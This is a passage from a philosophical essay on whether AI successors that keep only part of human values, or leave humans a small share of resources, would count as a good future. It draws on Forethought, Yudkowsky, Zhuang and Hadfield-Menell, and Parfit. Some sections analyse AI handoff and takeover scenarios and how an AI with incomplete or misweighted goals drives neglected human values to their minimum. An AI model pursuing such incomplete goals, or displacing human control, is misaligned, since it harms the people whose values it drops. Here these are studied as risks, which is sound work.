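The figures in the bounded column depend on the constant 0.001, which sets how soon value levels off. At 0.1, a 1 per cent share would be worth only 9 per cent. Forethought doubts that value levels off early enough for a small share to suffice. Earth's civilisation could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so if value is linear, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a large share could fall short on this view, because the best uses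 of resources may be far better than merely good ones. *No Easy Eutopia* also considers a model in which value is the product of many separate factors, so doing badly on one can ruin an otherwise excellent future.

Bounded views have problems of their own. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, then anything humans do adds only a tiny fraction to the total. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually flattens out is nearly a straight line, so value is linear in practice. The numbers in the table follow only if the limit is low and applies to the difference that our own civilisation makes.

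The value of a small share also depends on how we count bad things. Suppose that good and bad each have their own limit, and that one flourishing star system gets halfway to the limit on good. If civilisation filled all 10²² stars within reach and a single star system were as bad as the flourishing one is good, the bad would be halfway to its own limit, and the future would be worth less than 50 per cent however wonderful the other stars were. What happens in everyone else's territory therefore matters a great deal to humans with a small share. Their 1 per cent is worth 91 per cent only if the successors don't fill the remaining 99 per cent with suffering.

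Adding up all the good and bad before applying the limit avoids this problem but has a strange result. If millions of galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled out millions of galaxies of misery, adding one pleasant star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Forethought concludes that views on which a great future is easy to reach are possible but not very plausible.

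That conclusion seems too strong as an account of what most people hope for. Forethought's own example of a "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion happy people living in or near our solar system, free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. Plenty of people would be delighted by it and would not consider it a failure just because billions of galaxies stayed empty. They might change their minds after reflection, and an impartial judge might disagree with them.

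Someone unsure between the two views might average them. If they were equally confident in each, a 1 per cent share would be worth about 46 per cent as much as the best feasible future. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views, which Forethought thinks is implausible. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had supposed. Under this kind of averaging, that discovery would have cut the linear view's influence on choices between two small, familiar options to less than a billionth of what it had been. Forethought prefers methods of comparison that give the linear view more influence, which makes a small share look worse.

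### Trading nearby space for distant galaxies

People with a small share might be able to get more of what they value through moral trade, an exchange between parties with different values that makes the world better according to each party's values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, both think the world has improved.

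Dividing resources between groups with different values could bring huge gains on a cosmic scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want something like the common-sense utopia, while a smaller group holds the total view, that the value of a future is the sum of the welfare in it. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have every other galaxy. Each would get very nearly the best future it could imagine, because the first group has little use for distant galaxies and losing one galaxy would barely reduce the total welfare the second could create.

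The same arrangement might work between humans and AI successors. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of each of the 20 billion galaxies, including the Milky Way, and swap everything they own elsewhere for the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs give up less than one galaxy and receive the equivalent of about 200 million. The humans go from owning a hundredth of their own galaxy to owning all of it, which makes them better off if they care mainly about life near home.

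Differences other than location can also make trade worthwhile. Some groups may want planets warm enough to live on while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space, and some may be more willing to wait than others. Two groups can also share the same resources if one plan satisfies both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make deals easier, since it could write unbreakable contracts and search for bargains that humans would miss.

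Compromise can benefit both sides even when their goals conflict. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, racing against animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and scores victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so each expects 50 from the race. They could instead agree to eliminate the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, while keeping some of everything to preserve diversity. If each side values this compromise at 60, both expect 10 points more than from racing.

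How much each side can demand depends on its chance of winning a fight. Tomasik regrets this but sees no way around it. If humans have already lost control and their chance of winning is close to zero, they have little to offer that the successors couldn't simply take. Humans would do better to bargain while they still have power, or to build successors who care about them anyway.

Tomasik also thinks the easiest time to divide space is before anyone sends out the first probes. Representatives from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre. Their decisions would take just as long to travel back, and nobody could easily check whether anyone in distant galaxies was keeping their promises. But the parties' values might change over the billions of years an early agreement was supposed to last.

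### Linear views and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill's optimism largely disappears when both sides have linear values. Each side wants as many resources as possible for one very specific purpose. Unless a single use of resources happens to serve both purposes, the two sides can do little better than keep what they already have. Humans with linear values and a 1 per cent share would start and end with about 1 per cent of the possible value.

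Such cases could become more common. People tend to satisfy their limited wants first, so the richer they get, the more they spend on wants that are harder to satisfy. Some of those may be selfish, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival, and reflection may also make people's views diverge further. If abundance made both humans and successors linear valuers, they could no longer strike the easy bargain over the Milky Way.

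Having similar values does not necessarily make trade easier. Annie and Bob might agree that worship is the most important thing in life but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship can honour both gods. Similarly, successors that inherited a human love of conscious experience but disagreed with humans about which experiences were best could want the same resources for a different purpose. Successors that wanted only the cold, empty regions of space would be easier to bargain with, even though they had kept less of what humans value.

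Some agents would refuse to compromise even if they had much to gain from peace. Tomasik describes one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, this agent values getting half of it for certain at M²/4 and a 50 per cent chance of getting all of it at M²/2, so it would rather fight. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob then either loses the resources or sees the animals mistreated, and in both cases he would prefer a world without Alice. In an ordinary trade, he could refuse and be no worse off.

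Under the bounded formula, threats could cancel much or all of the value of a small human share. Suppose people have a 1 per cent share, worth 91 per cent of the maximum, and another group uses 0.1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats. Suppose also that, per unit of resources, the things this group creates are as bad as the human share is good. If bad things have their own limit and follow the same curve, they subtract 50 percentage points and leave 41. If the group uses 1 per cent of resources, the total is zero. Many people also think that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, and on that view the loss would be greater.

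Forethought therefore reaches different conclusions for different kinds of value. If a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats, a mostly-great future is likely only when value is bounded, good and bad are added together before the limit applies, and bad things don't weigh much more than good ones. If nobody carries out threats that destroy value, trade should produce a mostly-great future on every view considered except the linear ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth. People publish little on this, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. The people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to others even if no one carries out a threat.

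The value of a small share also depends on how power is distributed. If only a few people or AIs control the future, it is less likely that any of them holds the right values, and a minority that has nothing can't trade. Majority rule could also prevent good bargains, for example if most voters banned something that mattered little to them but a lot to a minority.

These arguments made MacAskill only slightly more optimistic. In an earlier book he had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through the case for trade, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

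### The argument over 1 per cent

Two people on the forum LessWrong roughly agreed that the future might reach 1 per cent of its possible value, but disagreed about whether that would be a failure. Their exchange followed Jacob Cannell's post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. AI researchers often compare building AI to the evolution of humans. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who use contraception, and some researchers take this as a warning that AIs may not pursue what their makers wanted. Cannell replies that humans have been an enormous success by evolution's standard, because there are so many of them.

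On Cannell's scale, extinction scores 0, a typical species of great ape scores 1, and humans score more than 10,000. One participant in the exchange instead compared humans with the maximum possible. The participant's best guess was that, if people build superintelligent AI that does what they want, the future would contain about 1 per cent of the greatest possible spread of human genes. The participant counted this as a failure for evolution and, reasoning from the analogy with evolution, guessed that a future shaped by AI would achieve about 1 per cent of the greatest possible human value.

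The other participant, who defended Cannell's argument, didn't think that reaching 1 per cent of the maximum was a failure in most endeavours. The largest possible fortune might be 100 trillion dollars, but nobody says that a person with 100 billion has failed at being rich. This participant added that the familiar warning is that AI will kill everyone, and that a future with 1 per cent of the possible value would prove that warning wrong.

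Both participants can be right about the numbers, because one was comparing the future with extinction and the other with the best that could happen. If the highest possible score on Cannell's scale were a million, a score of 10,000 would be 10,000 times better than a typical ape's and also 1 per cent of the maximum. A strand of human values that secured 1 per cent of the possible value would therefore pass the least demanding test of success and fail the strictest. It could also pass the middle test, since 1 per cent of a cosmic future might be far better than the world today.

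They could also disagree about what to count. A commenter on Cannell's post objected that evolution selects genes for their frequency relative to other genes, not their total number of copies. A gene that slightly helped its carriers could spread even if it eventually drove the whole species extinct. By this measure, people who could have many children but choose to have few are doing badly, however many humans there are. "Human value" is at least as hard to define as evolutionary success, and a successor civilisation might score well on total happiness but badly on friendship or freedom.

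The comparison with wealth is persuasive partly because money has diminishing returns. A person with 100 billion dollars has only a thousandth of the imagined maximum but can already buy almost anything a person could use. If human values also have diminishing returns, a future that devotes 1 per cent of its resources to them might have most of the possible value. The comparison fails if value is proportional to resources, because each missing galaxy would then be as great a loss as the one before.

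Forethought's gambles are a way to tell which of these someone believes. The defender chooses between the 1 per cent future for certain and a 2 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. If they keep the certain future, it is worth more than 2 per cent to them on Forethought's scale, and the 1 per cent figure must have measured something else, such as resources or population. If they take the gamble, they are calling the 1 per cent future a success while accepting a 98 per cent chance of extinction for a chance at something better.

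## The case for preserving a fixed core of human values

The fixed-core view holds that certain human values must survive intact. The main reason for holding it is the worry that human values depend on each other. If they do, successors who kept most of them but lost a few might do much worse by human standards, even with far more resources, than people who control only a small share. Those people can still use their share well because their values are complete.

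In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky would welcome a future very different from the present, such as a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, and he expects something like that if things go well. Without the inheritance, he expects a dull and pointless future, such as a universe full of paperclips.

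### Yudkowsky's premises

His argument relies on four claims:

1. Human values have many parts, and no simple rule generates them all.
2. Losing a single part can ruin a future in which all the others survive.
3. Minds that lack the missing part won't develop it just by becoming more intelligent.
4. Valuable things come about only if someone who values them works to create them.

Human values plausibly have many parts, since few people could write down everything they care about in one sentence. (A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, would disagree.) But having many parts doesn't make values fragile. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two ideas and compares fragility to a phone number. Dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to your friend. An encyclopaedia is also complex, but tearing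 out one page leaves the others just as useful. Yudkowsky has to show that human values are more like the phone number than the encyclopaedia.

Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each missing one thing that humans value. The first has nearly every human value but never gets bored, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. The second wants all the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third values everything except experience itself, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the third kind of mind is possible. He also doesn't think every human value is this important, only that more than one is.

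How bad these futures are depends on who is judging. A hedonist might consider the endless replay close to perfect. Others would find it a terrible waste but still prefer it to extinction, and Forethought's gambles can be used to measure how strongly. Anyone who would refuse to swap the replay for a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction thinks the replay is worth more than a tenth of that future, which is a substantial amount. The mind without experience is the most convincing case, since many people think nothing matters if nobody feels anything. All three minds also lack a value completely, and a weaker form of the value might be enough. For example, a mind that got bored after a thousand repetitions, where a human needs ten, would probably have a perfectly good life.

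Some people expect any intelligent mind to avoid repetition, because boredom seems useful. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient agent would explore only until further searching was no longer worthwhile, then repeat the best option it had found. He attributes the human desire for novelty for its own sake to an accident of evolution. His reply works if agents eventually reach a point where searching stops being useful, but those whose rivals keep changing their methods might never reach it. His claim was also easier to defend in 2009, before developers began training AIs on human writing, because those AIs are not random draws from the space of possible minds, even if their training guarantees only a record of human values.

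Yudkowsky allows an exception that weakens his conclusion. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and thinks people might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these. Such aliens would have inherited nothing from us. Neither have the Babyeaters in his novella, yet the human crew care desperately about the Babyeaters' children. A good future therefore seems to need successors with the right values, wherever they got them, and inheritance matters because those values are unlikely to arise by chance.

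The last claim is false if taken literally. Yudkowsky writes that "valuable things appear because a goal system that values them takes action", but nobody designed coral reefs, and natural selection produced love without valuing it. The claim is much more plausible about a future in which powerful successors rearrange everything within reach, because a reef that exists by luck would survive only until one of them wanted the seabed. The argument therefore also depends on successors pursuing their goals very hard. If they stopped when things were good enough, or left large regions alone, many good things they cared nothing about might survive.

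Yudkowsky adds that a lost value would probably never return, because nobody would be left who wanted it back. A mind that replayed one experience forever, for example, would be content. This is a strong reason to worry about core human values before successors take over.

### Values that multiply

Forethought considers a rule on which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. On this rule, if successors dropped one of ten equally important values, the future could lose far more than a tenth of its value. A future of happy, free clones would fall far short of the ideal, and so would one with a wide variety of happy drones. The total view already works a little like this. It multiplies the number of beings by their average welfare, so even a vast population adds nothing if its members feel nothing.

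Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. The best feasible future, which Forethought places at the 99.9th percentile in this example, scores about 0.48. A mostly-great future must score at least half of that, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures do.

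If a future scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth, multiplying the scores gives 0.05, so almost everything is lost, while averaging them gives 0.81. The table also includes an intermediate rule, which takes the fifth root of the product.

| Rule for combining five factors | Value with four at 1 and one at 0.05 | Expected value with random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fifth root of the product | 0.55 | 0.40 |
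| Average | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Forethought supports the product rule with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to an ordinary person's than to the wellbeing of someone who has everything. This is a good reason to reject the simple average, but it fits the fifth root of the product as well as the product itself. Those two rules agree about which of any two futures is better, and differ only about gambles. Under the product rule, the flawed future is worth a 5 per cent chance of a perfect one, and under the fifth root, a 55 per cent chance. Few people have intuitions precise enough to choose between these, so the figure of 0.03 deserves little weight.

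The factors may also be less independent than the model assumes. Successors who cared a lot about freedom would probably care somewhat about happiness too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value of the product would rise from 0.03 to about 0.17.

The model still helps define a core. Whether we use the product of the factors or its fifth root, a future that scores zero on any factor is worthless, however well it does on the others. We can count a value as part of the core if its complete absence would make a future worthless in this way. Someone who always takes an ordinary average has no core, because enough of one value can make up for the complete absence of another.

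### Values left off the list

Even if human values simply add up, successors with an incomplete set of them might do serious damage, because they would take resources away from whatever they had stopped caring about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model of a human and a robot in which the robot can stand for any AI.

The human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a lower bound. The robot's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

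Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lower bound. If one of these attributes were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal. The robot could therefore still improve the world by its own standards, so the world would not yet have settled.

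This might do little harm if the lower bounds are high, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for the conditions under which the human is sure to lose badly. The main one is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for any level of utility, the set of states that respect the resource limit and give the human at least that much utility is compact. If this holds, the robot will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low, provided that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the result does not hold for some incomplete goals. Diminishing returns can help satisfy the condition, because trades between attributes that are worthwhile at first become harmful if the robot keeps making them.

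In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which human value is the sum of two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can be negative. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The table shows his example and two variations.

| What the successors pursue | Happiness | Beauty | Human value |
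|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Both, with happiness counting ten times as much | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| Happiness alone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Happiness alone, where beauty can fall to −5 | 4.32 | −5 | −0.68 |

Successors who care only about happiness reduce human value from 6 to 4.25 if the world begins with three units of each attribute, but raise it from 4 to 4.25 if it begins with two. Neth points out that the lower bound protects people here, because the successors can't reduce beauty below zero. In the last row, beauty can fall below zero, and the successors destroy more value than they create.

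If only some human values survive, it therefore matters a great deal which ones successors drop. Successors with no sense of humour could at worst create a world without jokes, but successors who didn't mind pain could be far more dangerous, since pain has no obvious limit. However, the theorem assumes that reducing anything successors don't value always frees resources, and this is doubtful for extreme suffering. Uncaring successors would stop spending resources on anaesthetics, but they would have no reason to spend them on torture, so the result is best understood as a warning about neglect. Some values that successors no longer held for their own sake might also survive because they were useful, as honesty is in trade.

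It can fail in other ways too. In another of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty take the same resources to produce, but beauty is worth twice as much to humans. Successors who care only about beauty then do exactly what humans would want. Neth also thinks the compactness condition is too strict, because it excludes any view that sets a limit on how bad things can get. Incomplete goals can still do harm on such views, so successors aren't safe just because the condition fails.

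Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave the attributes missing from its goal as it found them, but it is hard to protect many things that nobody has identified. Alternatively, people could keep revising the goal, starting with whatever they currently care about most. This reliably helps if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best outcome for humans. But revision requires people who still hold the full set of values and have the power to impose them. An incomplete core is therefore much more dangerous after a permanent handoff, when there may be no such people, than in a system that people can still correct.

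Early results could also be misleading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they include only the first two in the system's goal. Overall utility rises at first, then falls as diversity and wellbeing suffer. Successors with an incomplete set of human values could similarly be a great success for a century before the losses outweighed the gains.

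Having the complete set of human values may not be enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study AIs that value everything humans value but trade it off differently. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers. If it cares enough about the number, it may serve huge quantities of food that nobody likes. Cross and colleagues prove that for every outcome in which no attribute could rise without another falling, some AI with the full set of values would prefer that outcome to all others. This is true even of the one that is worst by human standards. In Neth's world, the worst such outcome has a value of 4.25, the same as if the successors did not value beauty at all.

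This is awkward for the fixed-core view because the core then has to include how much each value matters, as well as the values themselves. But Cross and colleagues prove only that such AIs could exist, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They also suggest building AIs that don't maximise anything, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best. Such a successor might do tolerably well with slightly wrong values.

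No one can calculate the odds, so people have to guess. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, gave his guesses in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). His scale runs from a strong utopia, with at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value, through various "meh" outcomes to a strong dystopia. He expected the best outcomes from humans helped by superintelligent AI that shared their aims, and less good ones, by human standards, from aliens with similar help. He thought misaligned AI would most probably leave a universe with little consciousness and almost no value. Soares wrote this shortly before ChatGPT's release, when there was much less evidence about what AIs learn from human writing.

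### Candidates for the core

Nearly everyone who wants to preserve a fixed core of human values would include consciousness in it. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that its permanent disappearance from the universe would feel like a loss, maybe a total one. He thinks that, with luck, anything clever enough to outcompete humans will be at least as conscious as they are, but that perhaps only a few kinds of useful thinking involve consciousness.

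Successors could be conscious and in constant agony, though, so consciousness can't be the whole core. The successors might not even need to be conscious. AIs that felt nothing but looked after ten billion happy, free people for a million years would seem like a success, or at least much closer to one than a galaxy of suffering AIs. The important things in this case are that somebody is conscious and that whoever is in charge protects them.

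Adding welfare to the core would exclude the agony. But Forethought notes that the main theories of welfare agree about most practical questions only because money, health and education improve people's lives on all of them. A civilisation that could design new kinds of beings might fill space with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. This would be a great success if welfare is pleasant experience, but if welfare also requires things like knowledge and friendship, the machines would lack almost everything that matters. People who agreed to put welfare in the core without settling what it is would leave the most important decision to their successors.

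Alexander also hopes for distinct individuals. A trillion AI workers might each have their own memories and ambitions and still belong to a few owners, who switch each one off when it finishes a task. Most people would consider that a disaster. A single vast mind might learn, compose music and remember everyone who had ever lived. It would have nobody to befriend, which is a real loss, but it seems harsh to call that future a failure.

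Art is harder to judge. Alexander suggests that it may come mostly from the drive to signal to other people, and that music is a by-product of how human brains work, so AIs might have neither. He would accept art that humans couldn't understand, much as a caveman couldn't understand James Joyce's *Ulysses*. But then we would struggle to tell whether the successors were making art at all. Curiosity may be easier to recognise, but a civilisation could have plenty of it and still be cruel enough to vivisect other creatures. Gentle successors who never sang or wondered about the stars would disappoint many of us, though they would be much better than successors who cared only about making paperclips.

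Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, has two main criteria for a worthy successor. It should be conscious, and it should have what he calls autopoiesis, an ability to keep developing new powers and forms. These criteria suit someone who wants life to become as rich and powerful as possible, but they don't require kindness. An empire that enjoyed conquest and kept inventing better ways to conquer would meet both. The hundred billion happy people in Forethought's common-sense utopia might fail the second if they eventually decided they had developed enough.

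Combining candidate values helps. Of Yudkowsky's candidates, sympathy would exclude the vivisectionists and the conquerors, and boredom would exclude the endless replay. But sympathetic successors who loved novelty might still give everyone a stream of fresh, comforting illusions, which is close to Yudkowsky's case of feelings that aren't about anything real. We could add contact with reality to the list and then look for a case the longer list missed.

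Alexander's other worry remains even if the successors have all the traits he wants. In his most optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, squabble about politics and remember humans fondly. But suppose scientists detected an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, but Alexander still thinks humanity should fight them, and he appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property. A defender of the fixed-core view could include respect for these rights in the core. Someone else might say the example is about how successors gain power, whatever they value.

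### Objections to fixing a core

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to specify the core. Yudkowsky calls even his own short list "a fool's errand". His defenders can reply that people pass values on to their children without writing them down, and that an AI could also learn from examples. But somebody would then have to check whether the AI had learned the right values. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. Its ratings match people's for three of the settings, but it gives the highest rating to the one that makes two trains collide. With 30 switches there would be more than a billion settings, and a single disagreement could still cause a crash.

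That is a good reason to distrust any test that measures only how often an AI agrees with people, but it doesn't make the task hopeless. Railway engineers would check for collisions first instead of sampling settings at random, and people testing a successor could similarly concentrate on the outcomes they feared most. Cross and colleagues themselves expect that most of the natural goals that pass a strict test will suit humanity well. So it may be possible to specify a core well enough, even if not perfectly.

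A more serious objection is that earlier societies would have fixed the wrong values. Forethought points out that since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid social ranks. Often it wasn't obvious even to the victims that these things were wrong. Romans trying to preserve what they saw as the essentials of civilisation might well have included slavery. We may be making similar mistakes. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Forethought thinks this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

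One reply is that the core should contain only very general values. Many people who campaigned against slavery appealed to religious beliefs about compassion and equality that the slaveholders also professed. A fixed core of compassion would have allowed abolition, but not if it had also listed who deserved compassion. Yudkowsky's metamorals have a similar purpose, since he wants successors to inherit the human ability to improve on human morals. He argues that we need a standard to tell improvement from mere change, and that ours exists only in human brains.

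I think that reply is only partly successful, because standards for improving morals change as well.

 

Many societies have settled moral disputes by consulting scripture or the customs of their ancestors. Fixing those methods permanently might have blocked the same reforms as fixing a list of rules. General values are safer to fix than specific ones, but people choosing them today could still be wrong about which are general enough.

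General values also rule out less. A thin core, such as consciousness and compassion, is compatible with the comforting illusions and perhaps with the happiness machines. A thick core could exclude both, but it would have to settle questions on which people disagree deeply. Forethought describes people with different moral views who each see a different catastrophe in the present world, such as abortion, capitalism, the decline of faith or the destruction of nature. If people with any one of these views wrote a thick core, the others would think it locked in a terrible mistake. A society that policed such a core too anxiously could also become overbearing and stifle the openness it needed to notice its own errors.

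The treatment of digital minds shows how hard it is to stay neutral. If successors treat them as property, they may wrong an enormous number of beings. If successors give them full voting rights, digital minds could soon outnumber everyone else and take control, which people who think human values are especially important would consider a catastrophe. Leaving the question out of the core doesn't avoid the problem, because successors will still have to decide how to treat the digital minds they create.

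A compromise would be to set minimum levels for human values and let successors decide the rest. In Neth's example, if successors cared only about happiness but had to keep beauty at 3 or above, they would choose 3 units of beauty and 3.58 of happiness. That gives a human value of 6.58, or 99 per cent of the maximum. With a minimum of 1, people would get 78 per cent. Nobody would need to know the ideal balance between values to set such minimums, and successors could still develop their own interests. The first minimums could cover the worst dangers, by limiting suffering and guaranteeing that some beings remain conscious and free. But successors would have to respect the minimums even when they would gain by breaking them, and a minimum protects only the values that somebody thought to include. If nobody mentioned friendship, successors who didn't care about it could let it disappear.

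## Survival by degrees: what theories of personal identity imply

Most people's values change a lot between 15 and 75, and few people think of this as dying. If a person can survive such changes, perhaps humanity can survive through successors who keep only some of its values. The best-known philosophical support for this idea comes from Derek Parfit, although he was writing about individual people.

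### Dividing a person

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines that surgeons move a man's brain into a new body. The person who wakes up has his character and memories, so most of us would agree that he has survived. People have survived the destruction of half their brain, so he should also survive if the surgeons transplant one half and destroy the other. Parfit then imagines that they transplant each half into a different body, and two people wake up with his character and memories.

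The man can't be both of them, since they could live at opposite ends of the earth and never meet, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. But it seems absurd to say that he has died, because his relation to each would have counted as survival if the surgeons had destroyed the other half. Parfit asks how "a double success" could be a failure. He compares regarding division as death to thinking that a drug that doubles the human lifespan is fatal. He concludes that the man's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it isn't identity.

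In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defines more exactly what does matter. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, desire or trait. Two days in a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing of being 20, but if each day of her life was strongly connected to the one before, she is continuous with her younger self.

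Parfit's other main argument uses a range of imaginary operations called the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, surgeons do nothing to him. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build an exact copy of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. In between, they replace more and more of his cells with cells like hers, so the person who wakes up has fewer of his memories and more of hers. An early change might be a new fondness for acting.

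Parfit is plainly the person at the near end and plainly not the person at the far end. Anyone who thinks every case in between has a yes-or-no answer must believe that somewhere a difference of a few cells decides whether he survives, and that nobody could ever find out where. Parfit finds it easier to believe that the question sometimes has no answer. His analogy is a club that stops meeting and restarts years later with the same name and rules and some of its old members. If the club had no rule about restarting, there may be no fact about whether it is the same club, even though there is nothing left to discover.

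In a slow handoff, a civilisation's members, laws and values might become artificial bit by bit over several centuries. It might then be pointless to ask in which year humanity ended, but it would still make sense to ask, partway through, how much of it remained.

### Methuselah and the twentieth generation

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit that what matters in survival is mental continuity and connectedness, but he also held that what matters is identity. A New York University handout, *Lewis* (2001), sets out both claims. Lewis reconciled them by treating a person as a series of stages, much as a road is a series of stretches. Just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, two people share all the stages before the operation, and each of them survives it.

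Lewis's 1976 paper "Survival and Identity" applies this to Methuselah, who in the Bible lives for 969 years. Lewis supposes that Methuselah's memories and character fade so steadily that almost nothing of them is left after 137 years. He concludes that Methuselah's body houses many overlapping persons, each lasting 137 years. One runs from his birth to his 137th birthday, another from his first birthday to his 138th, and so on. The man of 900 is a different person from the man of 100, though nobody who knew him would have noticed the change. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) points out that on the standard psychological theory, by contrast, a future person can be you, and can have what matters in survival for you, even when no connectedness between you remains.

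The same disagreement arises for a lineage of successors. Suppose that each generation keeps 80 per cent of the values it received, that every value is equally likely to be lost, and that lost values never return. After n generations, a 0.8ⁿ share of human values remains.

| Generations after humans | Human values remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent |
| 2 | 64 per cent |
| 3 | 51 per cent |
| 4 | 41 per cent |
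| 10 | 11 per cent |
| 20 | 1 per cent |

If we use Parfit's threshold of a half, humans are strongly connected to the first three generations of successors but not to the fourth. But each generation is strongly connected to the next, so continuity holds to the twentieth and beyond. By Lewis's method, there would be 18 overlapping civilisations, each four generations long. Wittgenstein's thread has the same weakness when no fibre runs its whole length. In Shkrob's terms, about 99 in every 100 human values would be dead by the end, although no single step looked alarming.

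Even if each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous one's values, the overlap with the original values would fall below half after 69 generations. That would take about 1,700 years at 25 years per generation, but under six years for AIs that redesigned themselves every month. Much more survives if some values are exempt from loss. If successors always protected 30 per cent of human values and lost a fifth of the others in each generation, 31 per cent would remain after twenty generations, compared with 1 per cent if none were protected.

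Parfit argued in 1971 that connectedness was more important to survival than continuity. In his later book he says he knows of no argument that either matters more, but he firmly rejects the view that only continuity matters. Most people would deeply regret losing all their memories of their past, even if the chain of memories from day to day never broke. They would also regret ceasing to love the people they now love, and they want some parts of their character to stay the same.

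The case for connectedness seems even stronger with values. An unbroken chain that ends in a love of prime numbers, like the earlier lineage, is no comfort to someone who cares about compassion. Continuity might still matter if each generation had good grounds for the changes it made, but only because of those grounds.

Losing connections can also be an improvement. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the resulting person, and he would welcome the change. He thinks the value of a person's relation to a later self depends both on how connected they are and on how good the later self's features are. The percentages in the table are therefore poor measures of success by themselves. If a fifth of what humans now value is cruelty, revenge and dominating others,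 the first generation could be better for losing exactly that fifth.

### From persons to humanity

Someone who wants to apply Parfit's theory to successors could argue like this:

1. What matters in a person's survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which can be partial.
2. Humanity survives in the way that a person does.
3. Shared values can provide enough of what matters, without shared memories or experiences.
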